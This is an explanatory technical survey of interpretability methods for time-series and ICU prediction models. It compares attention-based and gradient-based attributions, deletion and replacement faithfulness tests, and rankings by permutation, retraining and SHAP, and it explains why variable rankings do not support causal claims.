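Several larger deletion tests cover attention weights and post-hoc methods rather than contribution scores. They follow a dispute that began in language research. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often agreed poorly with importance measures based on gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs. They also found that very different weights could give almost the same prediction. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) likewise found that large weights did not reliably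 indicate what a classifier's decision depended on.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each prediction, so it was unclear whether any trained model would produce them. They also argued that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

*Benchmarking Attention-Based Interpretability of Deep Learning in Multivariate Time Series Predictions* (Barić, Fumić and colleagues, 2021) cites work in which specially adapted models gave attention weights that were both faithful and plausible. It calls weights faithful if a larger weight means a larger effect on the prediction, and plausible if people can understand them as a justification.

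Contribution scores in an additive network address only part of the criticism. They include both the observation score and the weight, but the network can still give the same output with different weights and therefore different contribution scores.

### Attention with and without gradients

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about attention in models of hospital records. Fan and colleagues found that an attention-based method was the most faithful of six, while Yeo and colleagues found a case in which attention weights were hardly better than random.

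Fan and colleagues used the MIMIC-IV database to predict death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each of these three tasks, they trained a Transformer, a recurrent network called StageNet, and a version of StageNet with an added attention layer. They explained roughly 1,000 samples per task and scored each method by comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

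Chefer's attention-based method multiplies attention weights by their gradients and combines the results across layers. It applies only to the two models with attention, so it could be tested on six of the nine pairings of model and task. The other methods could be tested on all nine.

| Method | Pairings won against random scores | Pairings won by Chefer's method against it |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer's method | 6 of 6 | |
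| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | 4 of 6 |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

DeepLIFT traces differences from a reference input back through the network's layers. DeepLIFT and LIME each did worse than random scores in three of nine pairings. GIM, the gradient correction by Edin and colleagues, did worse than random scores in two.

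The lead of Chefer's method over integrated gradients is uncertain. If the two were equally good, Chefer's method would still win at least four of six independent comparisons about a third of the time. The table also shows only the number of wins, not their size, and one of the models was poor, since the Transformer predicted length of stay with 24% accuracy, against 59% for StageNet. Chefer's method was, however, about 15 times faster than integrated gradients.

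Yeo and colleagues trained several networks on 48-hour records from MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV to predict death, readmission within 30 days, and a stay of more than seven days. When STraTS, one of these networks, predicted readmission on MIMIC-III, ranking observations by attention gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.008, compared with 0.006 for random ranking and 0.057 for integrated gradients.

The two studies can both be right mainly because Chefer's method includes gradients. In an additive network, if we treat the weights as separate inputs, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the weight α_i is the observation score s_i. Multiplying the weight by its gradient gives α_i × s_i, which is the contribution score. The weight alone omits the observation score, so it can be the same for a reading that strongly raises the risk and one with no effect of its own. In a deep Transformer,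 Chefer's method combines many such products and no longer splits the prediction exactly, so its success is only indirect evidence in favor of contribution scores.

How researchers remove observations also matters. Yeo and colleagues either deleted them or replaced each value with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable. The 0.008 figure comes from replacement. The next table gives the average comprehensiveness over all three tasks and both databases. The first two models sort values into bins, and HyMaTE combines a Transformer with another type of sequence network.

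| Model | Attention, deleted | Integrated gradients, deleted | Attention, replaced | Integrated gradients, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with binned values | 0.191 | 0.112 | 0.053 | 0.060 |
| The same, pretrained | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.019 | 0.051 |
| HyMaTE | 0.143 | 0.066 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| STraTS | 0.038 | 0.095 | 0.016 | 0.067 |

Attention did better than integrated gradients on three of the four models when the observations were deleted. When they were replaced, it did clearly worse on two models and about equally well on the other two. Random scores stayed below 0.01 throughout.

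The formulas for additive networks suggest why. If the raw numbers stay fixed, deleting reading k lowers the log-odds by α_k (s_k − S) / (1 − α_k), where S is the average observation score, so a large weight makes a large change more likely. Replacing a value changes the log-odds by roughly α_k times the change in the observation score. Replacing a heart rate of 120 with 118 barely changes that score, so the output barely changes even if the weight is large.

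The replacement test also suits the way Yeo and colleagues used integrated gradients. They tried two baselines and kept each variable's median, which scored higher on faithfulness. With this baseline, the attributions reflect how far a value is from normal, which is close to what a replacement changes.

STraTS is the exception in the table, probably because its vectors become more alike from layer to layer. Yeo and colleagues found this in their version of STraTS and attributed their own method's poor result on the model to it. If the pooled vectors are nearly identical, it hardly matters which one gets the largest weight. I-STraTS pools the original embeddings, which do not become more alike in this way, so the poor result for attention in STraTS may not apply to I-STraTS.

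Faithfulness can also depend on the patients. Yeo and colleagues applied a model trained on MIMIC-III to later patients from MIMIC-IV. Its AUROC for predicting death stayed almost the same (0.861 and 0.864), but the comprehensiveness of integrated gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045. The comprehensiveness of attention barely changed (0.100 and 0.097). A ranking that passes a deletion test at one hospital therefore needs a new test at another, even if the model is just as accurate there.

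A very high comprehensiveness is not always a good sign, because the inputs that change a model's output most need not be the ones a doctor would worry about. DynaMask searches for the deletions that change a prediction most, so it in effect optimizes for the test, and it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.252 on STraTS when observations were deleted. But when Yeo and colleagues checked whether each method gave higher scores to readings that a standard severity scale counts as abnormal, DynaMask's AUROC on STraTS was 0.50, no better than chance.

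### Deleted readings and unrealistic records

A common objection to deletion tests is that they create inputs unlike any in the training data, so a large change in the output may show only that the model reacts erratically to unfamiliar inputs. PatchDecomp's test is open to this objection because its inputs include the hour of the day, and replacing a day's hours with their mean sets every time step to about 11:30.

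Yeo and colleagues compared three ways to remove a reading:

- **Deletion** takes the reading out of the record.
- **Median replacement** keeps the reading but gives it the variable's median value in the training data.
- **Neighbour replacement** gives it the value of the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable.

They prefer neighbour replacement as the most realistic method, but it is a weak test for stable variables because the new value may be almost the same as the old one. Median replacement can produce contradictions, such as a normal lactate level during severe shock.

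The objection is weaker for deletion in models that take a list of observations, such as I-STraTS, because the shortened list is still a valid record. A table-based model needs some value in the empty cell. Most patients in MIMIC-III had no lactate result, so a list without one is not unusual.

Yeo and colleagues' results for random readings fit this view. In all five models, replacing these readings with medians changed the predictions more than deleting them did. For STraTS, the average change was 0.025 with medians and 0.009 with deletion. This does not prove that the median records were unrealistic, since replacing a sick patient's readings with normal values should lower the predicted risk.

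Deletion can still produce records unlike those the model was trained on. Almost every ICU patient has heart-rate readings, so a record without any is unusual, and so is a record that has lost half of its observations. Deleting a few readings at a time keeps the test closer to real data. Another option is to delete random readings during training, so that the model is also trained on shortened records.

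Deleting an observation also removes the information that someone took the measurement, so a record without a lactate test may look like that of a healthier patient. To test the effect of the result alone, researchers have to change the value but keep the observation in the record. A thorough test of I-STraTS would include both deleting observations and changing their values, since its contribution scores combine the effect of the result with the effect of the measurement having been taken.

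### Artificial data with known drivers

With real data, nobody knows which variables determine the outcome, so researchers can generate artificial series by a known rule and check whether the explanations recover that rule.

Barić and colleagues tested four forecasting models with attention on ten datasets they built, starting with constant series and adding complexity step by step. In some, each series depended only on its own past. In others, one series determined all the rest, or the rule changed with the value of the first series. One dataset came from the Ising model of magnetism. It had 100 magnetic spins on a square grid, each influenced only by its four neighbours, so a correct explanation of a spin's next state should single out those four.

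Most of the models forecast well, but their attention weights often pointed to the wrong series. Only IMV-LSTM, a recurrent network, combined good forecasts with correct weights. It stores the information from each variable in a separate row of its internal state, so each row's weight refers to only one variable. This resembles the design rule for additive networks. It cannot fully explain the correct weights, however, because TCDF, another of the models, also processes each series with its own filter before combining them.

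On the data from simulated physical and statistical systems, IMV-LSTM's weights became more accurate as the data became more complex, possibly because simple data leave the weights undetermined. If every series is constant, for example, a model can make perfect forecasts with any weights.

An earlier benchmark by Ismail and colleagues, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), tested saliency methods, which score each input of a trained model, mostly using gradients. On artificial data with known important inputs, the methods often failed to identify both the right variable and the right time. To address this, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the time steps first and then the variables within each step. In Yeo and colleagues' replacement test, this two-step method did slightly better than integrated gradients on all five models.

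An explanation can give the wrong answer on artificial data and still describe the model correctly. Suppose series A determines both B and C, and the model forecasts C from B because B carries the same information as A. An explanation that points to B is then faithful to the model, even though A determines C in the data. A deletion test can check this. If deleting B changes the forecast and deleting A does not, the scores describe the model correctly. When the contributions sum exactly to the prediction, there are fewer possible causes of the wrong answer to check, but the weights in an additive network may still hide part of the forecast's dependence on A.

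### Which methods the studies tested

Only some of these experiments bear directly on contribution scores.

| Study | Explanations tested | Built-in contribution scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Tomioka and Yoshimura | PatchDecomp's contributions | Yes |
| Richman and Wüthrich | LocalGLMnet's terms, on ordinary tables | Yes |
| Early and colleagues | MILLET's scores for time points | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | Gradient-weighted attention and five post-hoc methods | No |
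| Yeo and colleagues | Attention, post-hoc methods and their own dictionary | No |
| Barić and colleagues | Attention weights | No |
| Ismail and colleagues | Saliency methods | No |

None of the seven tested the scores of RETAIN or I-STraTS. The papers that introduced these two models support the scores mainly with examples of single patients. Yeo and colleagues' results for STraTS can't replace such a test, because STraTS pools vectors that already mix information from different readings.

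Researchers could test I-STraTS directly with little computation. For each of 1,000 patients, they would rank the readings in four ways: by the weight α_i alone, by the contribution score α_i × s_i, by the centred score α_i × (s_i − S), and at random. They would then delete the top 5%, 10% and 20% of readings in each ranking, treating positive and negative scores separately where the ranking has both, and run the model on each shortened record. This would take at most 25,000 runs, including one on each full record.

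If a deletion hardly changes the raw numbers, the centred scores should be the best predictor of how much the prediction changes. If they do no better than a random ranking, the Transformer's recalculated weights cause most of the change, and the contribution scores are weak evidence of what the prediction depends on.

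## What a ranking does and does not say about variables, patients and causes

A variable ranking built from contribution scores describes a model, although researchers who publish one usually want to say something about patients or a disease. Other common rankings measure other things, so they can order the same variables differently even when every ranking is computed correctly.

### Three other ways to rank variables

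Permutation importance measures how much worse a finished model predicts when one variable no longer belongs to the right patient. We shuffle the values of variable v among the test records, run the model again and compare the errors:

permutation importance of v = average loss after shuffling v − average loss on the original records

The loss can be any measure of error, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

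The second method trains a new model without the variable, which lets the other variables take over its role. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO:

retraining importance of v = average loss of a model trained without v − average loss of the full model

Mean absolute SHAP averages the size of the variable's SHAP value φ over all P records:

mean absolute SHAP of v = (|φ_1v| + |φ_2v| + … + |φ_Pv|) / P

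This has the same form as the average absolute net contribution, with SHAP values in place of contributions. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) point out in *xplainfi*, a paper on software for such rankings, that mean absolute SHAP is on the scale of the model's output, whereas the two methods above give scores on the scale of its errors. Contribution scores are also on the output scale. Neither contribution scores nor SHAP values use the actual outcomes of the patients whose predictions they explain, so a model that predicts badly can produce a ranking that looks as clear as a good model's.

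### Two blood tests with the same information

In an example with invented numbers, haemoglobin and haematocrit, the two closely related blood tests from earlier, each have only two values, +1 for low and −1 for high, and they agree in practically every patient. A plain additive model predicts a severity score by adding 0.6 times the haemoglobin value, 0.4 times the haematocrit value and a lactate term. The lactate term is +1.5 in 10% of patients, −1.5 in another 10%, and 0 in the rest. Lactate is independent of the other two tests, and the predictions differ from the true scores only by random noise.

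| Ranking | Haemoglobin | Haematocrit | Lactate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute contribution | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Permutation importance, squared error | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Retraining without the variable, squared error | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Lactate has the smallest average contribution because it contributes nothing in 80% of patients. It ranks first by permutation because squaring the errors gives more weight to the few patients in whom its contribution is large. Shuffling haemoglobin reverses the sign of its contribution in half of the patients, which changes their predictions by 1.2 and adds 1.44 / 2 = 0.72 to the average squared error.

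A model retrained without haemoglobin gives haematocrit a coefficient of 1.0 and predicts just as well. The two blood tests have equal SHAP values because revealing either one also reveals the other. The test revealed first gets the whole effect of 1.0 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5 over the two orders.

Some SHAP software replaces a hidden input with a value drawn independently of the other inputs. The SHAP row would then be identical to the contribution row. Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026), in *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, stress that how a method replaces absent inputs can substantially change what its ranking means, so anyone publishing a SHAP ranking should state how absent inputs were replaced.

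Each blood test has a zero in the retraining row, but removing both and retraining raises the squared error by 1.0, more than twice the increase for lactate. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) criticizes LOCO for missing the value of a group of related variables in this way. Leaving out the whole group at once solves this problem.

A model with coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9 would predict equally well, because the two tests agree. Haematocrit would rank far above haemoglobin by contribution (0.90 against 0.10) and by permutation (1.62 against 0.02), while the retraining and SHAP rows would stay the same. Coefficients of 3 and −2 would also give the same predictions, with large contributions that mostly cancel. Credit can therefore move between correlated variables when a model is retrained.

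### How far real rankings disagree

Different methods sometimes produce similar rankings on real data. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* compared permutation importance with SHAP for six models that predict death from breast cancer in the presence of other causes of death. In one dataset of 1,936 patients and nine variables, permutation importance ranked chemotherapy first, followed by two gene markers, MKI67 and PGR, with little variation between models. The SHAP rankings were very similar, although some variables changed places, and the other datasets showed similar agreement. Near-duplicates are less likely among nine variables than among the 129 in Tipirneni and Reddy's hospital records, so this result may not carry over to intensive care.

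The same experiment shows that two models can rank the variables in almost the same order and still give the same patient noticeably different risks. Two of the neural networks, DeSurv and DeepHit, had broadly similar patterns of contributions over time, but DeSurv was among the most accurate models and DeepHit was often the least accurate. DeepHit's predictions for individual patients also correlated least with those of the other models.

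When variables are correlated, shuffling a variable and retraining without it can give different measures of its importance. In a simulation by Burk and colleagues, the outcome is 2x_1 + x_3 plus a little noise. Another variable, x_2, has a correlation of 0.8 with x_1 but no effect of its own. Shuffling x_1 worsened the predictions of a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, 3.7 times as much as shuffling x_3. Retraining without x_1 worsened them only 1.5 times as much as retraining without x_3, because x_2 could partly replace x_1.

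*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two accurate models have different permutation rankings. The example uses 10,000 simulated records with five variables, of which x_1 and x_2 were near-copies of each other and unrelated to the outcome. A linear model with interactions explained 99.7% of the variation in the outcome, and a random forest explained 99.4%. The linear model had learned the useless term 0.36x_1 − 0.36x_2, which is almost zero in the unshuffled records. Shuffling x_1 destroys its match with x_2, so the term is no longer close to zero and the predictions get worse. Permutation importance therefore correctly identified both variables as relevant to the linear model, which uses them, but it would be wrong to conclude that they are related to the outcome.

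### "The model used this variable"

Contribution scores come closer to supporting the claim that a variable moved the model's predictions than any other claim people make from a ranking. If the reference point is fixed, the variable's average absolute contribution is how much its own terms moved the predictions, on average.

In a network with context-dependent weights, a ranking built from contribution scores reflects only the direct contributions of each variable's own readings. The scores leave out how a variable changes the weights of other readings, so supporting a claim about its whole effect requires a test that removes the variable.

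### "The model needs this variable"

"Model" can mean one trained network or whatever network the same procedure would produce from new data. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) explains that results from permutation apply only to the trained model, while results from retraining can be generalized to the learning algorithm. Burk and colleagues add that a claim about the algorithm requires training on several samples of the data, because a single pair of models may differ by chance.

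A study of brain injuries shows how much the variables a model uses can differ from those it needs. In *Mining the contribution of intensive care clinical course to outcome*, Bhattacharyay, Caruso and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on 1,166 variables from 1,550 patients at 65 European centres to predict how well each patient would function six months after injury. To explain large changes in a patient's predicted outcome, they used TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences. Its scores are estimates from altered records, not exact terms of the prediction.

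The doctors' prognoses, recorded when the patient left the emergency room, had the highest scores. But when the researchers retrained the networks without any of the doctors' impressions, the share of the variation in outcomes that the networks explained did not fall significantly until a week after admission, when the drop was 4.7% (confidence interval 0.2% to 9.2%). Doctors form a prognosis from the scan, the patient's age and the neurological examination, and the networks already had most of that information.

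The doctors' prognoses resemble the haemoglobin test in the invented example, except that it takes a combination of many other variables to replace them, which a table of pairwise correlations might not reveal. Only retraining shows that the hospital could stop recording these prognoses with little loss of accuracy in the first days. In the same study, ten standard variables from the first day explained 86% as much as all 1,166 variables did at 24 hours, so the networks needed few of the variables they had.

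### "The variable carries information about the outcome"

The claim that a biomarker helps predict a disease is about patients, so a fact about one model can't settle it. Ewald and colleagues distinguish two versions of the claim. The biomarker may help when it is the only thing we know about a patient, or it may still help when we already know everything else in the record. The first version matters to a doctor looking for signs of the disease, and the second to a doctor deciding whether an expensive test is necessary.

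We can test whether a variable is predictive on its own by training a model on that variable alone and comparing it with a model that always makes the same prediction. We can test whether the variable adds information to the others by comparing the full model with one retrained without it. Both tests assume that the models are close to the best possible, because a weak model may miss information in the data.

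Neither kind of information implies the other. Haemoglobin predicts the severity score well on its own but adds nothing once we know the haematocrit. The poison and antidote from the section on context show the reverse. If half of the people took each substance, independently of the other, then knowing whether someone took just one of them does not help to predict whether they are in danger, but knowing about both lets us predict it perfectly.

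A variable can have large contributions even if it carries no information about the outcome. In another of Ewald and colleagues' examples, the outcome is pure noise, x_2 is an exact copy of x_1, and the model predicts x_1 − x_2, which is always 0. Both variables have substantial contributions, which cancel out in every record. Shuffling x_1 still raises the expected squared error from 1 to 3.

In a time series, the commonest near-duplicates are consecutive readings of the same variable. Cardenas and colleagues adapt an existing method, ghost variables, to this problem. The method replaces one past value with an estimate from the other past values, so that only the information unique to that value disappears. The relevance of the value h steps back is the average change in the prediction:

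relevance of lag h = average of (original prediction − prediction with the estimated value)²

One test of the method used an artificial series in which each value equals 0.4 times the previous one, minus 0.5 times the value three steps back, plus noise. The value two steps back is not in the formula, so a good explanation should give it no importance, even though it is correlated with its neighbours. Its relevance was close to zero for a classical forecasting model, and for a recurrent network it was far below that of the values one and three steps back. The same method could show how much an hourly heart rate reading adds to the readings before and after it. For hospital records, it would need a model that can estimate each reading at irregular times.

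*Feature Importance* (2023) reviews definitions of importance in regression. It concludes that no measure is perfect and recommends a variation of LOCO as the simplest and most reliable. This recommendation is for measuring importance in the underlying population, which the review distinguishes from importance in a fitted model and from causal importance.

### "Changing the variable would change the outcome"

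Choi and colleagues, who developed RETAIN, added two heart drugs to a patient's record, and the predicted risk of heart failure fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. They wrote that this "suggests that taking proper medications can help the patient" reduce the risk. The drugs may well help, but the predicted risk would have fallen by the same amount even if the drugs had no effect.

In an invented example, 100 patients have a mild form of irregular heartbeat and 100 have a severe form. Heart failure develops in 10% of the mild cases and 40% of the severe ones, and a drug changes neither rate. Because of the drug's side effects, doctors prescribe it to 80 of the patients with the mild form but only 20 of those with the severe form.

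| | Mild cases | Severe cases | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 80 | 20 | 8 + 8 = 16% |
| Without the drug | 20 | 80 | 2 + 32 = 34% |

If the records do not show how severe the irregular heartbeat is, the best possible model predicts a 34% risk of heart failure for an untreated patient and 16% for a treated one. Adding the drug to an untreated patient's record therefore more than halves the predicted risk. The lower prediction is accurate because patients with this drug in their record develop heart failure less often, but giving the drug to the untreated patients would not change their risk.

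Choi and colleagues matched cases and controls, but the matching does not make the groups equal in the severity of their heart disease. The drop of three percentage points could come from the drugs, the way doctors choose whom to treat, or better general care for patients who receive these prescriptions. The experiment also altered only one record, so it shows only that the model associates the drug codes with lower risk in that record.

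Bhattacharyay and colleagues met the same problem when drugs to prevent blood clots consistently raised the predicted recovery of their brain-injury patients. They attribute this mainly to selection, since doctors give these drugs to patients with a lower risk of bleeding in the skull. They draw the opposite conclusion and warn against any causal reading of the scores.

Selection can also make a useful treatment look harmful. *A reproducible and extensible framework for benchmarking competing risks survival models* reports that chemotherapy had the largest influence on predicted death from breast cancer, and notes that doctors may give it to patients with more severe disease. Chemotherapy raised the predicted risk among patients who later died of breast cancer and lowered it among those who died of something else. A reader who took these scores as causal effects would conclude that chemotherapy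 makes some patients more likely to die of breast cancer and others less likely.

It is unclear what "changing the variable" means for a laboratory value. We can replace a lactate of 4 with 1 in the record and rerun the model to see how its prediction changes, but a doctor cannot change a patient's lactate alone, because any treatment that lowers it also affects the circulation, the breathing or the infection behind it. Different treatments that lower lactate by the same amount may have different effects on survival.

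A trial that assigns the treatment at random gives the best support for a causal claim, because the treated and untreated groups then differ only by chance. Without a trial, researchers can compare similar patients who did and did not receive the treatment, but they must assume that the records include everything that influenced both the prescription and the outcome. No importance measure can confirm that assumption, and greater predictive accuracy does not make it more plausible.

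### Ordering a test and getting a result

Bhattacharyay and colleagues gave missing values separate scores, which show part of the effect of ordering a test. Their model sorts the values of each numerical variable into bins and learns a vector for each bin and another for "missing", so TimeSHAP can score a missing measurement like any other entry in the record.

Some of these scores were substantial. A missing education level lowered the predicted recovery, and a missing heart rate on arrival at the emergency room raised it. Neither missing value can plausibly affect recovery directly. Perhaps some patients' education level was missing because they were unconscious and had no relatives present for staff to ask, but this cannot be confirmed from the scores.

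Where a test was done also mattered. Some laboratory values, such as glucose, contributed significantly when measured in the emergency room but not when measured in the intensive care unit. A ranking that combined glucose measurements from both settings into one variable would have hidden this difference.

A score for "missing" still does not separate the decision to test from the result when the test did take place. For a model that takes a list of observations, two versions of permutation importance can do this:

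1. Shuffle the lactate results among all recorded lactate readings, but leave every reading at its original time in its original patient's record. The increase in loss shows how much the model gains from the results.
2. Exchange complete lactate histories between patients, including the times and the absence of any test. The increase in loss shows how much it gains from the results and the testing pattern together.

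Suppose the loss rises by 0.004 in the first version and by 0.010 in the second. The testing pattern then accounts for roughly 0.006 of the 0.010, more than half of lactate's importance to this model. Both versions can create unlikely records, which is a reason to repeat the test with exchanges only between patients in a similar condition.

A second check is to retrain the model in three versions, one with the full lactate readings, one with only the times of the tests, and one with no information about lactate. Al Attrach and colleagues used a similar design to test the parts of the STraTS embedding, and the results depended on the task.

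If a hospital began to measure lactate in every patient on arrival, the presence of a test would no longer indicate that a clinician was concerned. A model trained before this change would still add the same amount to the predicted risk of tested patients, including many whom nobody was worried about.

### Whether a ranking helps anyone decide

A correct ranking may still be useless to the people who receive it. De Felice and colleagues argue that a time-series model should make its predictions through variables and relationships that experts already use, a property they call semantic alignment. A doctor may struggle to reason about "timestep 47" but can work with "onset of tachycardia", an abnormally fast heart rate. An engineer monitoring a machine thinks in terms of overheating and accumulated thermal stress, and wants to know how the stress will develop.

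They propose a network with three stages. An encoder estimates such concepts from the raw measurements, a second stage predicts how the concepts will change, and a decoder computes the final prediction from them. Training penalizes errors in the current concepts, the future concepts and the final prediction. If a doctor corrects one concept, the model updates everything computed from it.

Contribution scores partly meet this standard. A doctor can understand "lactate of 6.0 at 03:00", but no doctor can follow the Transformer that produces the weight attached to it. A list of several hundred scored readings also does not contain statements such as "lactate is rising despite treatment".

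De Felice and colleagues also discuss the main objections to their position. One is that a transparent calculation is enough, which they accept only if the inputs already correspond to the concepts experts reason with. Laboratory results come closer to this than raw waveforms do, so the objection has some force for hospital records. Another is that requiring meaningful concepts reduces accuracy. They reply that concept-based models have matched the accuracy of unrestricted ones, and that a model can keep an extra, uninterpretable path for whatever the concepts miss. They acknowledge that information can then bypass the concepts, which brings back part of the original problem.

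The objection about labeling work is harder to dismiss, because someone has to label the concepts in the training data, possibly at every time step. De Felice and colleagues suggest that language models could propose and label concepts, and that labeling every few time steps might be enough. In medicine, doctors would still have to check the labels. The hospital model by Oded and Shahar is a mixed precedent, because simple statistical categories worked about as well as its medical concepts.

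Most explanations in this field are much simpler. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of these, 64 included some form of explanation, most often SHAP. The explanation was usually a ranking of variables for the whole population, computed after training. Few studies connected it to a risk threshold, a treatment decision or doctors' behaviour, and only three evaluated a model prospectively.

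The variables that appeared most often in these rankings include age, lactate, kidney function and the use of drugs that raise blood pressure. This agreement is weak confirmation because 69 of the 75 studies used data from the MIMIC databases, so many of them analysed overlapping groups of patients from the same Boston hospital, with the same testing practices. Mazza and colleagues also judged 45 of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

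To find out whether a ranking is useful, researchers would have to test it on its readers. They could randomly assign doctors to see a patient's predicted risk alone or the same risk with contribution scores, then compare the accuracy of their judgements and the treatments they choose. Some of the predictions should be deliberately wrong, to test whether the scores help doctors recognize errors or only make them more confident in every prediction, including the wrong ones, which could do harm. The trial should also check whether the doctors understand the scale of the scores, because AI specialists had trouble with log-odds in the JPMorgan study.

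### Wording the result

Suppose lactate has the highest importance index in an I-STraTS model for death in hospital, with an invented value of 0.40, and still ranks first after the researchers retrain the model with four other seeds. The following sentence is justified:

Lactate had the largest average absolute net contribution to the model's predicted log-odds of death in hospital, at 0.40 across 10,000 patients in the test set. Contributions were measured from the training average, and patients without a lactate test counted as zero. The 0.40 therefore reflects both the lactate results and doctors' decisions to order the test.

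The next sentence describes the same result but makes claims that would require retraining without lactate, data from other hospitals and a clinical trial:

> "Lactate is the most important driver of death in intensive care, and lowering it early could save lives."
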